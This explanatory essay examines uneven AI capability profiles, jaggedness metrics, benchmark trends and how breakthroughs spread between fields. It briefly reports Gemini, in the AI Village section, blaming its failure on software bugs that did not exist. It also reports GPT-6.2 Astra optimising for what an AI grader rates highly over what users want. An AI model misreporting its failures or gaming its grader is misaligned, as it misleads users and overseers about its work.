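# Uneven AI abilities and how breakthroughs in one field spread to others

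## What uneven AI ability means and how a breakthrough can spread

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve faster at some tasks than at others. A system can beat every human at one task and fail at another that most people find easy. Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness. Forecasters have to account for it, because a record in mathematics may or may not indicate progress in medicine or law.

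A system's *capability profile* is its performance listed by task or field instead of as one score. *Jaggedness* is how much the pattern of strengths and weaknesses in that profile differs from the human pattern. A *breakthrough* is a result in one field that beats the best humans or the best earlier method.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from a Stanford University institute, pairs a strength with a weakness. Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points, enough for gold, at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school mathematicians. On ClockBench, a test of reading clocks with hands, the best model got the time right about half the time. People manage 90.1%, according to R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index*. These are figures of April 2026, and later models may do better. With two more tests that R&D World takes from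 the same survey, one can write out a very small profile:

| Test | Best AI score | Human score | AI against humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science questions) | 93% | 81.2% (experts) | about 12 points above |
| ClockBench (clocks with hands) | about 50% | 90.1% | about 40 points below |
| PaperArena (scientific research work) | 38.8% | 83.5% (PhD experts) | about 45 points below |

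The AI column averages about 61% and the human column about 85%. AI leads at science questions, but someone who saw only the averages would think it trails there.

The table mixes systems, because the best model on one test need not be the best on another, but single models are uneven too. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, gave an example in her 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*. The leading models of 2024 answered around half of the GPQA science questions correctly but struggled to tell whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. She guessed that her three-year-old would be able to do the line task within a year but would be nowhere near answering the science questions.

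People are uneven too. A fine pianist may be hopeless at chess, and nobody multiplies ten-digit numbers as fast as a pocket calculator. But human unevenness follows a familiar pattern. As The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* puts it, one kind of skill often predicts similar skills, and we assume that an olympiad medallist can read a clock. Jaggedness is a departure from that pattern, so the word has no meaning without a human comparison. The olympiad compares a system with gifted teenagers, while GPQA compares it with experts. Anyone building a jaggedness index, which expresses the departure as a number, has to choose the comparison group first.

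### Where the idea comes from

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec described an early example of uneven AI ability, now called Moravec's paradox. He wrote that it is fairly easy to get computers to perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He argued that seeing and moving feel effortless to us because natural selection has refined them over hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract thought is a recent ability that seems hard only because we are bad at it.

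In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan disputes both the paradox and the explanation for it. He argues that nobody has tested the paradox, and that a test would need a fair sample of tasks. Researchers mostly ignore tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered scripts. Without those tasks, the rest will inevitably make it look as if what is easy for people is hard for machines. He also points to computer vision, long a standard example of a "hard" problem, where performance improved sharply around 2012. His argument seems right against treating the paradox as a law that predicts what comes next, but it doesn't refute the weaker claim that how hard a task feels to a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for a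 machine.

The word "jagged" comes from an experiment on office work. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy. The working paper appeared in September 2023 and the journal version in March 2026, according to *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) from Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute. The trial used the April 2023 version of GPT-4. Every consultant first did a task unaided. The researchers then randomly assigned them to continue without AI, to use GPT-4, or to use GPT-4 after some instruction in how to prompt it.

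In one arm, 385 consultants worked through up to 18 tasks on inventing and launching a shoe, such as dividing up the market and drafting a press release. Pretests had shown that GPT-4 could handle these tasks, which put them "inside the frontier". Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster, and human graders rated their answers about 32% higher on average. Consultants in the lower half at the start improved by 31%, compared with 11% for those in the upper half.

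The other 373 consultants had to advise a chief executive on which brand had the most potential for growth. Details in the interview notes overturned the answer that the spreadsheet suggested, and GPT-4 tended to miss them. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants chose correctly, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 plus the prompting instruction. The average fall across the two GPT-4 groups was 19 percentage points. Yet their recommendations scored higher for coherence, at 6.9 and 7.3, against 5.9 for the unaided group.

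GPT-4 is long out of date, so this result is historical. The researchers picked the brand case because GPT-4 would struggle with it, so the 19-point figure is not an estimate of how often AI misleads professionals. The trial does show that ordinary consulting work includes such tasks, and that many consultants failed to notice when they were working on one.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, introduced the phrase "jagged intelligence" as his own in a post on 25 July 2024. O'Toole (2026) reconstructs the exchange that followed in *Phrase*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list. Three minutes after the post, Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers behind the consultant trial, replied with a link to the 2023 paper, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across it before. Karpathy's phrase has a slightly different meaning. It describes the models alone, whereas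 the "frontier" separates tasks on which people do better with AI from tasks on which they do worse. His examples, in *Jagged Intelligence* (2024), included a model that solved complex mathematics problems but rated 9.11 as larger than 9.9, and models that could name thousands of dog and flower species but could not tell whether two circles overlapped. He thought these flaws could be fixed. Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI founder, has since said, in remarks quoted in the Yale Review essay, that models generalise far worse than people and that the problem is "very fundamental".

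Most of those particular errors now look dated. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, written in late 2026, Mollick calls Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. He still finds important areas where it falls well behind people, but he says these gaps are harder to describe now that they no longer come from simple errors and hallucinations (made-up claims stated confidently). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains more bluntly that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. These are experienced users' impressions, not measurements, but they suggest that the models still have weaknesses, though in different places than before.

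A profile therefore describes one model at one date. Karpathy says in The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* that people who have tried only a free chatbot are judging a different system from people who use the newest models with good supporting software.

### Specialised systems and general models

A specialised system is built for a single field. A protein-structure predictor, for example, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence but cannot attempt a legal question. That doesn't make it jagged, any more than being unable to keep a firm's accounts makes a pocket calculator jagged. The Indian Express uses the calculator to make a point about jobs, noting that it did not replace the accountant even though it is far faster than any person at arithmetic.

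A general model accepts almost any task that can be put into words, so its profile includes both strengths and weaknesses. Most general models today are large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from enormous amounts of text. They are not the best at every task, despite being general. According to R&D World, GPN-Star, a genomics model with 200 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour), outperformed a model nearly 200 times its size.

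Forecasters make mistakes when they talk about "AI" as if it were a single system. A list of AI's achievements may combine those of a protein predictor, a Go program and a chatbot, but no existing system has all of these abilities.

### Reinforcement learning and checkable tasks

An LLM first learns to predict the next word of a text. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model makes several attempts at a problem, a scorer marks each one, and the training software changes the model's parameters so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. This repeats over thousands of problems. Nobody has to show the model how to reach a good answer, as long as there is a way to identify one. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), wrote that models trained this way develop strategies that look like reasoning to humans, such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations.

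All of this depends on how answers are scored. A checkable task is one whose answers a machine can easily and automatically judge right or wrong, such as a formal proof, which a program can verify line by line, or software that comes with tests. Toner's examples of the opposite are business strategy, where results take years to appear, and planning a summer of camps for two or three children, which is not intellectually demanding but has no obvious score. In his review of 2025, reprinted in Weichart (2026), *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Karpathy writes that models "spike" in ability near the checkable fields. Checkability also comes in degrees. Where no sure test exists, developers can have another AI model grade the answers, but training then rewards whatever that grader rates highly. Mowshowitz finds GPT-6.2 Astra very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what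 the user wanted.

### Three ways a breakthrough can spread

A breakthrough can spread through *reuse of a result*, where another field uses what the AI found. For example, a drug chemist might look up a protein shape computed by AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's structure predictor. It can also spread through *reuse of a method*, where people rebuild its technique for another field, as DeepMind did when it adapted the training behind its Go program AlphaGo to chess. *Transfer of ability* happens when a model trained on one field becomes better at another without being trained on it. Veo 3, a video generator discussed in Stanford HAI's report, may be an example, because it could solve mazes although its makers had not trained it to.

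The evidence needed for a claimed case depends on whether a finding, a technique, or the skill of a single model crossed from one field to the other. A claim that a result was reused needs evidence that people in the second field work with the finding, whether or not the AI can do anything else. A claim that a method was reused needs evidence of a second system that works and of whatever the technique requires, which for reinforcement learning is a usable score. A claim of transfer needs one model's scores in the second field before and after training in the first, and some assurance that the training included no material from the second field. The Veo 3 claim is only as strong as that assurance, since a large stock of videos may well contain mazes.

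Evidence that a breakthrough has spread in one of these ways is not evidence that it has spread in another. Even if a thousand laboratories used AlphaFold's structures, that would not show that AlphaFold had learned any chemistry beyond its own task. Similarly, a chess program built like AlphaGo does not show that AlphaGo could play chess. A specialised predictor also cannot transfer its ability to a field whose questions it cannot take in, so a forecaster who looked only for transfer would dismiss it even if its results were changing a whole science.

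The olympiad gold is little evidence that AI will soon produce first-rate legal arguments, though it could still do so. Lawyers have no use for the proofs, so the result itself can't be reused. If reinforcement learning produced the mathematical skill, reusing that method would require a way to score legal arguments. Narayanan points out that a machine can't write millions of legal arguments and get immediate, accurate feedback on which are good, as a chess program can with its games. Someone might develop a good enough grader, but the medal is no reason to expect one. The remaining possibility is transfer, where training in mathematics also improves the model's legal work. Testing for that would mean comparing the same model's scores on legal work before and after its mathematical training.

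Some cases look like transfer but probably owe little to it. *The Shape of AI*, Mollick's post on One Useful Thing, describes how AI-made slide decks suddenly improved after Google released Nano Banana Pro, an image generator. Earlier models had to build slides by writing code, and the results were dull. With the new generator, Google's NotebookLM could draw each slide as a picture. The language model had long been able to summarise a book for a talk, but poor images were the bottleneck, the step that limits the whole process however fast the other steps become. Google removed that bottleneck by combining two systems, which doesn't require the language model itself to improve. Someone who attributed the better slides to transfer would expect similar jumps in fields where images were never the problem.

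## Measuring an uneven profile and following it over time

The table of science questions, clocks and research tasks shows that AI systems are uneven, but it can't show whether they are becoming more or less so. Measuring that change requires the same tests and the same human comparison at two dates, and the result depends heavily on choices researchers make before they run a model.

### Choosing the abilities, the people and the set-up

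Measuring an uneven profile requires a list of abilities. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a Google DeepMind paper, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) describe three kinds of list. One is a cognitive list, which uses categories from psychology such as reasoning, memory and perception. Psychologists have already settled on ten to twenty broad categories, so the list is short. But a model that passes a memory test may not do well at work that needs memory, and a list based on human minds may leave out skills that only machines have.

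A practical list has headings such as writing, coding and mathematics. Buyers of AI find it easier to interpret, and many existing tests follow it. But O\*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations, has 232 work activities, and its European counterpart has about 14,000 skills, so anyone who wants a short list has little principle for choosing among them. An economic list starts from what people use AI for. It suits policymakers, but people's use of AI lags behind its abilities, and the value of a task changes as AI enters the economy.

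A forecaster who wants to know whether strength in mathematics will spread to medicine or law should probably use the practical list, because it is divided by field, as the question is. The cognitive list is more useful for a job that has no test of its own, because the forecaster can still ask which abilities the job needs. In either case, it's best to choose the list before looking at any scores, since with hundreds of benchmarks available, one can find a subset to support almost any conclusion.

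The next step is to choose a human baseline, for which Morris and colleagues suggest either a representative sample of adults or a sample of experts. They call a model smooth if its strengths and weaknesses follow the same pattern as the group's. Data on average adults is easier to find, but experts are the better comparison for judging whether AI can do a skilled job.

The last choice is whether to test the model alone or with tools. R&D World describes a TikTok user who asked ChatGPT's voice mode to time a mile run, stopped it after a few seconds, and was told the run had taken 10 minutes and 12 seconds. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, explained that the voice model had no tool for starting a timer. Testing the model alone would reveal a weakness in timekeeping that should disappear from tests of the product once OpenAI adds a timer. A person without a watch couldn't time a mile accurately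 either, but would know that ten minutes hadn't passed. Morris and colleagues compare the model alone with unaided people for simplicity, but add that tests of whole products may be more informative about usability.

### The jaggedness index

The next step is to convert every score to a scale based on human scores. The model's z-score on a test is its score *x* minus the human average *μ*, divided by the human standard deviation *σ*, which measures how widely people's scores vary. A z-score of 1 means the model scored one standard deviation above the human average, which is better than about 84% of people if human scores follow a bell curve.

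Morris and colleagues then clip the z-scores at a limit *C*, for which they use 3 as an example. Anything above *C* counts as *C*, and anything below −*C* counts as −*C*:

z′ = max(−C, min(C, (x − μ) / σ))

Without a limit, a single test on which people score almost nothing could swamp all the others. The jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of the clipped z-scores across the *N* tests in the profile, where z̄′ is their average:

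J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (z′ − z̄′)² ]

*J* is zero, meaning the profile is perfectly smooth, when the model is better than people by the same amount on every test or worse by the same amount on every test. Its largest possible value is *C*, which it reaches only when half the tests are at the top limit and half at the bottom.

The paper's worked example uses two tests. AIME 2025 is a 15-question American mathematics contest for strong school students. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one.

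| Model and test | Human average | Human standard deviation | Model's score | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 75% | 0.47 |

With only two tests, *J* is half the distance between the two z-scores. That distance is about 3.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so its *J* is 1.50, and 1.82 for Gemini 3 Pro, so its *J* is 0.91. The change from one generation to the next is −0.60, and a negative change means a smoother model. The average z-score rose from 0.49 to 1.38. Gemini 3 Pro did better on both tests, but it gained about 1.5 standard deviations on the visual puzzles and only 0.3 in mathematics, which closed much of the gap.

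Morris and colleagues offer this example to illustrate the arithmetic and don't endorse the two benchmarks. Two tests are far too few for a profile, but they are enough to show how the index behaves.

### Where the index misleads

The highest possible z-score is (15 − 6.24) / 3.5, or 2.50, on AIME and (100 − 64.2) / 22.8, or 1.57, on the visual puzzles. Any model with full marks on both has a *J* of half the difference, about 0.47, which is less than a third of Gemini 2.5 Pro's value. Yet the model's mathematics could again be far ahead of its vision, and the index would not show it. It's also odd that a system with no errors counts as somewhat jagged merely because people's scores are spread differently on the two tests.

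Most of the fall in *J* from 1.50 to 0.91 comes from the visual puzzles rather than from an artefact of this kind. Even if Gemini 3 Pro had scored full marks in mathematics, its *J* would have been only about 1.01. But the two tests left little room for higher scores, so a forecaster who extended the trend by another generation or two would be extrapolating the tests' ceilings.

Clipping hides growth in a similar way. Suppose a model moves from 3 to 6 standard deviations above people on a harder mathematics test while its visual z-score stays at 0. Unclipped, *J* doubles from 1.5 to 3, but with *C* set at 3 it stays at 1.5. Morris and colleagues concede that the limit is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to a human level, such as 2.3 for the 99th percentile or 3.1 for the 99.9th. They also mention a median-based measure of spread, which is less sensitive to extreme values. A human-level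 limit is reasonable for judging whether a model can replace a competent person, but it is a poor choice for following breakthroughs because most of them lie above the limit.

*J* depends on the baseline as much as on the ceiling. In the example, the mathematics comparison is with contest students, whom the paper treats as experts, while the visual comparison is with people in general. If the mathematics baseline were instead average adults who could answer hardly any of the questions, both Gemini models would reach the limit of 3 in mathematics, and *J* would be about 2.01 and 1.26 instead of 1.50 and 0.91. The direction of change would be the same, but a difference between two laboratories' values of *J* could reflect different baselines as well as different models.

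*J* can also fall because a model got worse at mathematics, so the index is best read beside the average and the individual z-scores. It also helps to mark the tests on which a model is close to full marks. When scores on a test get that high, the record keeper should choose a harder replacement and run both the old model and the new one on it, so that results remain comparable over time.

### Two other kinds of profile

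*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures AI by its cognitive abilities. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides human thinking into ten domains, following the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of intelligence, which psychologists built from a century of test data. Each domain is worth 10 points, so an AI that meets the standard in all ten scores 100.

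| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total score more than doubled from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but the unevenness didn't shrink. The standard deviation of the ten domain scores rose from about 2.7 points to 3.1. All of that increase comes from long-term memory storage, the ability to learn something new and keep it, where both models scored zero. Without that domain, the standard deviation barely changes, from about 2.7 to 2.6. This measure differs from *J* because the scores are capped at 10 and are not in human standard deviations. The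 cap also means that the profile records weaknesses but not how far a strength exceeds an educated adult's level, as with GPT-5's mathematics.

The equal weights are also a choice. They allow a system to score 90 even if it can't remember anything from one week to the next, which would rule it out of many jobs. GPT-5 is now an old model, so its zero for memory may not apply to current models, though some later evidence suggests the weakness has lasted. In July, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, introduced EBR-bench, which tests whether a system gets better at a complex board game by playing it. Epoch AI interprets the first results as showing that AI struggles to learn from experience.

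In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) tried to link the cognitive list to the practical one. They started with 18 abilities and wrote a scale for each, from 0 (a question doesn't need it) to 5 (a question needs a level that only a small minority of people have). Two language models then graded about 19,500 questions from 22 existing benchmarks on these scales. The researchers dropped two abilities on which the graders disagreed and merged the remaining 16 into eight, because some nearly always appeared together in the same questions.

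A statistical model then estimates the system's chance of answering a question correctly. For each ability the question needs, it subtracts the level the question demands from the system's level. It then combines these margins, giving the lowest ones the most weight, and converts the result into a probability. The researchers can also run the equations in reverse, starting from a record of right and wrong answers, to find the ability levels that best explain it. They tested this on 20 simulated systems whose abilities they had set, and the recovered profiles had nearly the right shape (a correlation of 0.92). The simulated data came from the same assumptions used to analyse it, so the test can't show that real systems fail in the way those assumptions describe.

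The six real systems came from Google and OpenAI, and most were small or older models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their profiles were very similar. All were strong in factual knowledge, language and social understanding, and they were generally weak at planning actions, reasoning about how to use things, and keeping track of objects. The best system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, stood out in planning, with an estimated level of 4.25 against 2.37 for the next best, though reasoning about objects was among its weakest abilities.

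On average, the six systems correctly answered 59.0% of the questions involving factual knowledge and 56.8% of those involving practical reasoning, yet the inferred levels for these abilities are 5.59 and 1.22. Almost every question needs both abilities, so raw accuracy can't separate them. That is why the researchers wanted a model, but it also means the size of the gap between the levels depends on that model. Prunty and colleagues warn that a level 4 in one ability isn't equivalent to a level 4 in another, so the profile is safer for comparing two systems on one ability than for ranking one system's abilities against each other.

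For the other half of the study, 410 workers in six kinds of job each picked the five most important activities in their job and divided 100 points among the abilities each activity needed. Planning, factual knowledge, working memory and language got the most weight in nearly every activity, from warehouse checks to sales. If the estimates are roughly right, planning is widely needed and is also one of the models' weak spots, except in the strongest model tested.

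### The common factor

The similar profiles in the workplace study are part of a much wider pattern. A model that beats another on one benchmark usually beats it on others. Epoch AI compared the rankings of models on pairs of benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. The correlation was nearly as high for benchmarks from different categories, such as coding and mathematics, as for benchmarks from the same category.

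The *common factor* is the part of these differences between models that one underlying number accounts for. To extract it, analysts put the models in rows and the benchmarks in columns, rescale each column to the same average and spread, and find the weighted sum of the columns that captures as much of the variation between rows as possible. This sum is called the first principal component. If every pair of *k* tests has the same correlation *r*, the component's share of the variation is (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*. For four tests, that share is 92.5% at a correlation of 0.90 and 80% at 0.73.

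In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that the first component explained 90% of the variance in scores for 19 models on five benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports about half for a wider collection. Krakauer gives 40 to 60% as typical for human intelligence tests.

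Much of the disagreement between these figures has simple causes. One is the number of tests. By the formula above, two tests that correlate at 0.5 give a share of 75%, while 20 tests with the same correlation between each pair give 52.5%. The range of release dates also matters because, as Epoch AI points out, models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any benchmark. The method of analysis changes the result too. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an early analysis of 29 models that allowed for three separate but correlated factors, the largest of which accounted for 33%.

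Krakauer tried to avoid the problem of dates by analysing each period separately on the same four benchmarks. The first component's share of the variation was 92% for models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% for the next half-year, and 64% from September 2024, when developers began to release models that work through long chains of reasoning. The last period contains only four models, whose scores can vary in at most three independent directions, so the first component would account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random. Krakauer treats the finding as provisional. If it held, it would be important because it would mean that models were starting to specialise.

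The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the common factor to score models over time. It gives each model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness, all fitted together so that an S-shaped curve predicts the benchmark scores as closely as possible. Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and requires at least four benchmark results before it rates a model. Its great advantage is that it can compare models from different years, even if no single benchmark was easy enough for the old ones and hard enough for the new. But faults in the benchmarks carry over to the index, including when developers have trained their models to pass particular benchmarks. A highly specialised model can also score low despite being excellent in its own field.

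A more basic limitation is that the common factor describes differences between models, so a weakness that all models share hardly affects it. If three models score 60, 70 and 80 on science questions and 10, 20 and 30 on reading clocks, the two tests correlate perfectly and one factor accounts for all the differences between the models. Yet all three are far worse at reading clocks than people are. A strong common factor is therefore compatible with extreme jaggedness, and it is not evidence that models are becoming more like people.

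In Epoch AI's analysis, a second component remains after the main factor. It gives positive weight to tests of long computer tasks and negative weight to some tests of vision and advanced mathematics. It was only borderline significant, and the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence its name, "Claudiness". Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) later measured the same thing with separate indices for the two fields. Claude models had consistently done better in software and worse in mathematics than their general scores would predict, though by Opus 4.6 and 4.7 the mathematics gap was under one point.

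Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* scales each field's index to the general one. If a model has a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155, it does as well in mathematics as one would expect of a model rated 160 overall. Because of the scaling, the higher mathematics index doesn't show that AI has progressed faster in mathematics. Correlated scores also don't show that training in one field helps in another, because a developer who worked on every field separately but at the same time would produce similar scores.

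### How the profile has changed

The steepest recorded changes are on the ARC-AGI puzzles. The best score on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the puzzles in the worked example, was 3.0% in May 2025. OpenAI self-reported a score of 95.0% in September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 replaced the static grids with interactive environments that people can solve. When it came out in March 2026, the highest score by a leading model was 0.50%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July.

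In September the foundation published two ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference comes from the harness, the software that passes the task to the model and carries out its moves. The lower score comes from the standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare models from different companies. The higher score comes from a harness with OpenAI-designed features for managing what the model keeps in context. Both scores are informative, but plotting 30.16% and 99.9% on the same line would present a change in software as a change in the model.

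Clock reading has been measured less often. The 40-point gap between the best model and people comes from a single measurement, so it can't show how fast the gap is closing. A second measurement would be comparable only if it used the same clocks and the same rules about tools.

Comparing many fields requires a common unit. One candidate is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, first used the measure on software and research tasks. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) applied it to nine benchmarks. In software, mathematics contests and science questions, it found horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes at a 50% success rate, doubling every two to six months. On tasks that involve operating a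 computer through its screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. Tesla's self-driving improved much more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months.

A 50-fold gap is less than six doublings. At four months per doubling, that is just under two years, which fits METR's remark that computer use was about two years behind. METR also cautioned that the data were noisy. For several benchmarks it had only overall scores and had to assume how steeply success falls with task length. The measure did not work for video understanding, where the length of a video had little to do with difficulty. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes and 67.4% of those about videos of 30 to 60 minutes.

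These horizons are long out of date, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, in a copy from September 2026, still describes horizons as varying by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Equal ratios between horizons don't necessarily mean equal differences in difficulty, however. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Their software tasks can't show whether the same holds for computer use, but if it does, a field with a two-minute horizon could catch up surprisingly quickly at first.

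Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) made the broadest later comparison, in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They had 41 language models attempt examples of more than 6,000 written tasks from O\*NET, and people with experience of the work rated the answers. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits. Success rates ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in the written parts of installation, maintenance and repair. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60% to over 70%. The newer leading models were better than the older ones by about the same amount on short and long tasks.

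This difference of 19 percentage points can be consistent with METR's finding that time horizons differ between fields by several orders of magnitude, because success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer. In the data of Mertens and colleagues, making a task ten times longer lowers the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by only 0.27. The gap between 49.8% and 69.0% is 0.81 in log-odds, so at that slope a task would have to be 1,000 times longer to lower success by as much. The slope varies between kinds of job, so the 1,000 is only an illustration, but it shows that fields can be close together in success rates and far apart in time horizons on the same data. The success rate is the better measure for forecasting whether staff will accept AI drafts, and the time horizon is better for forecasting how long a system can work alone.

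By one measure, models' success rates still fall faster than people's as tasks get longer, and this has changed little while horizons have grown. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, divided the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time by the length it completes half the time. A lower ratio means that success falls more gently as tasks get longer. The ratio has stayed at about 0.2 from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos, although the 50% horizon grew 240-fold, from 4 minutes to 16 hours. The figure for people is 0.04. This difference may be peculiar to software tasks, because success falls far more gently with length in the worker-rated tasks.

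The most recent impressions, from Ethan Mollick's tests of Claude Fable 5.2 for One Useful Thing in November 2026, suggest that the failures an expert user meets are now mostly failures of taste and judgement. He asked the model to recreate the poet W. H. Auden's notoriously demanding 1941 literature course. It read Auden's published criticism, produced a website covering 35 works, and made no major errors that he or other AI systems could find. Its first version was accurate but joyless. When he asked for something beautiful, it built a children's game with bells to ring. Each problem took minutes to fix, but the model hadn't identified any of them itself.

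An economics paper Mollick requested was similarly uneven. He rates its research design as better than he would expect from a second-year doctoral student, but the paper ran to 182 pages because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. He isn't sure how much of this was due to the AI and how much to his own instructions. He also didn't give the same assignments to people, some of whom would have written a dull website too. These results can therefore suggest what to test, but they can't be used as scores in a profile.

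### Do weaknesses close on their own?

If AI improves everywhere at once, a weakness that nobody is working on should shrink along with the rest. But if weaknesses shrink mainly after someone builds a benchmark for them, the unmeasured ones could last for years, and a profile based on well-known benchmarks would make the system's abilities look more even than they are.

The ARC-AGI results favour the second view. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3 when that test came out. ARC-AGI-3 is interactive, so it differs in more than difficulty, but the model's gains on the old puzzles were of almost no use on it. Within six months of its release, another company's model scored 62.7%. METR suspected something similar in its own comparison, where the benchmarks may come from the very fields where researchers expect progress in the following months.

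Mineault and colleagues argue that progress concentrates where training data and measurements are plentiful. In the tests that companies published with Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, they found little that would measure abilities such as monitoring one's own mistakes. Their example is a request for a small web application to practise three chess endgames. The models of late 2025 wrote hundreds of lines of working code but set up impossible positions on the board. Mineault and colleagues add that developers might fix this fault before the article appears, which would tend to support their argument.

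The worker-rated tasks are the best evidence on the other side. Mertens and colleagues found steady gains across thousands of ordinary tasks, most of which have surely never had a public benchmark. Those gains are hard to explain by developers targeting one named weakness after another. However, the researchers first used GPT-4 to select tasks on which a language model would cut the time needed by at least 10%. That filter removes the tasks at which models are hopeless, which are the ones in question here.

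The evidence suggests that models improve slowly and broadly at work they can already partly do, and overcome sharp weaknesses much faster once someone has measured them. I trust the first finding more than the second, because nobody has tracked sharp weaknesses over time that developers didn't know about.

A forecaster can run a small version of that missing study. In February 2026 a question spread online about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. In one test that R&D World describes, 42 of 53 models answered "walk", even though the car has to get there too. Any developer can now train a model to answer that question. To check whether the underlying fault is gone, the forecaster can write 20 or 30 questions with the same structure but a different errand, such as taking a bicycle to a repair shop next door, and keep them off the internet. The forecaster then runs the old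 and new models on all the questions, several times each. If the new model gets the car wash right but does no better than the old one on the private questions, the developer has fixed only the car wash question and the underlying weakness remains.

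## Working out why the strengths lie where they do

Private questions like those about the bicycle can show that a weakness remains, but not what causes it. A forecaster needs to know the cause because some weaknesses disappear once a developer adds the right training examples, while others could last for years.

The first step is to break the job into parts and find the part that fails. Toner describes AI Village, a website where models use computers to pursue a shared goal. In one season, the goal was to sell merchandise. Google's Gemini lost and wrote a blog post blaming software bugs, such as an unresponsive "publish" button. With one exception, the bugs didn't exist, and Gemini had failed to click in the right place. It would have been a mistake to attribute its result to poor business sense when the weakness was in using the computer.

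The next step is to compare the failed part with a similar task the model succeeds at, and to ask what differs. Toner lists four causes of unevenness: checkability, whether the context can be written down, hostile settings and physical work. Two other causes are the supply of training data and the choices of AI laboratories.

| Cause | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkability | The model does well where a program can score answers and badly on similar tasks where none can | The model also fails at similar tasks that a program can score |
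| Training data | Success falls as questions become less like the training examples | The weakness survives training on many more examples |
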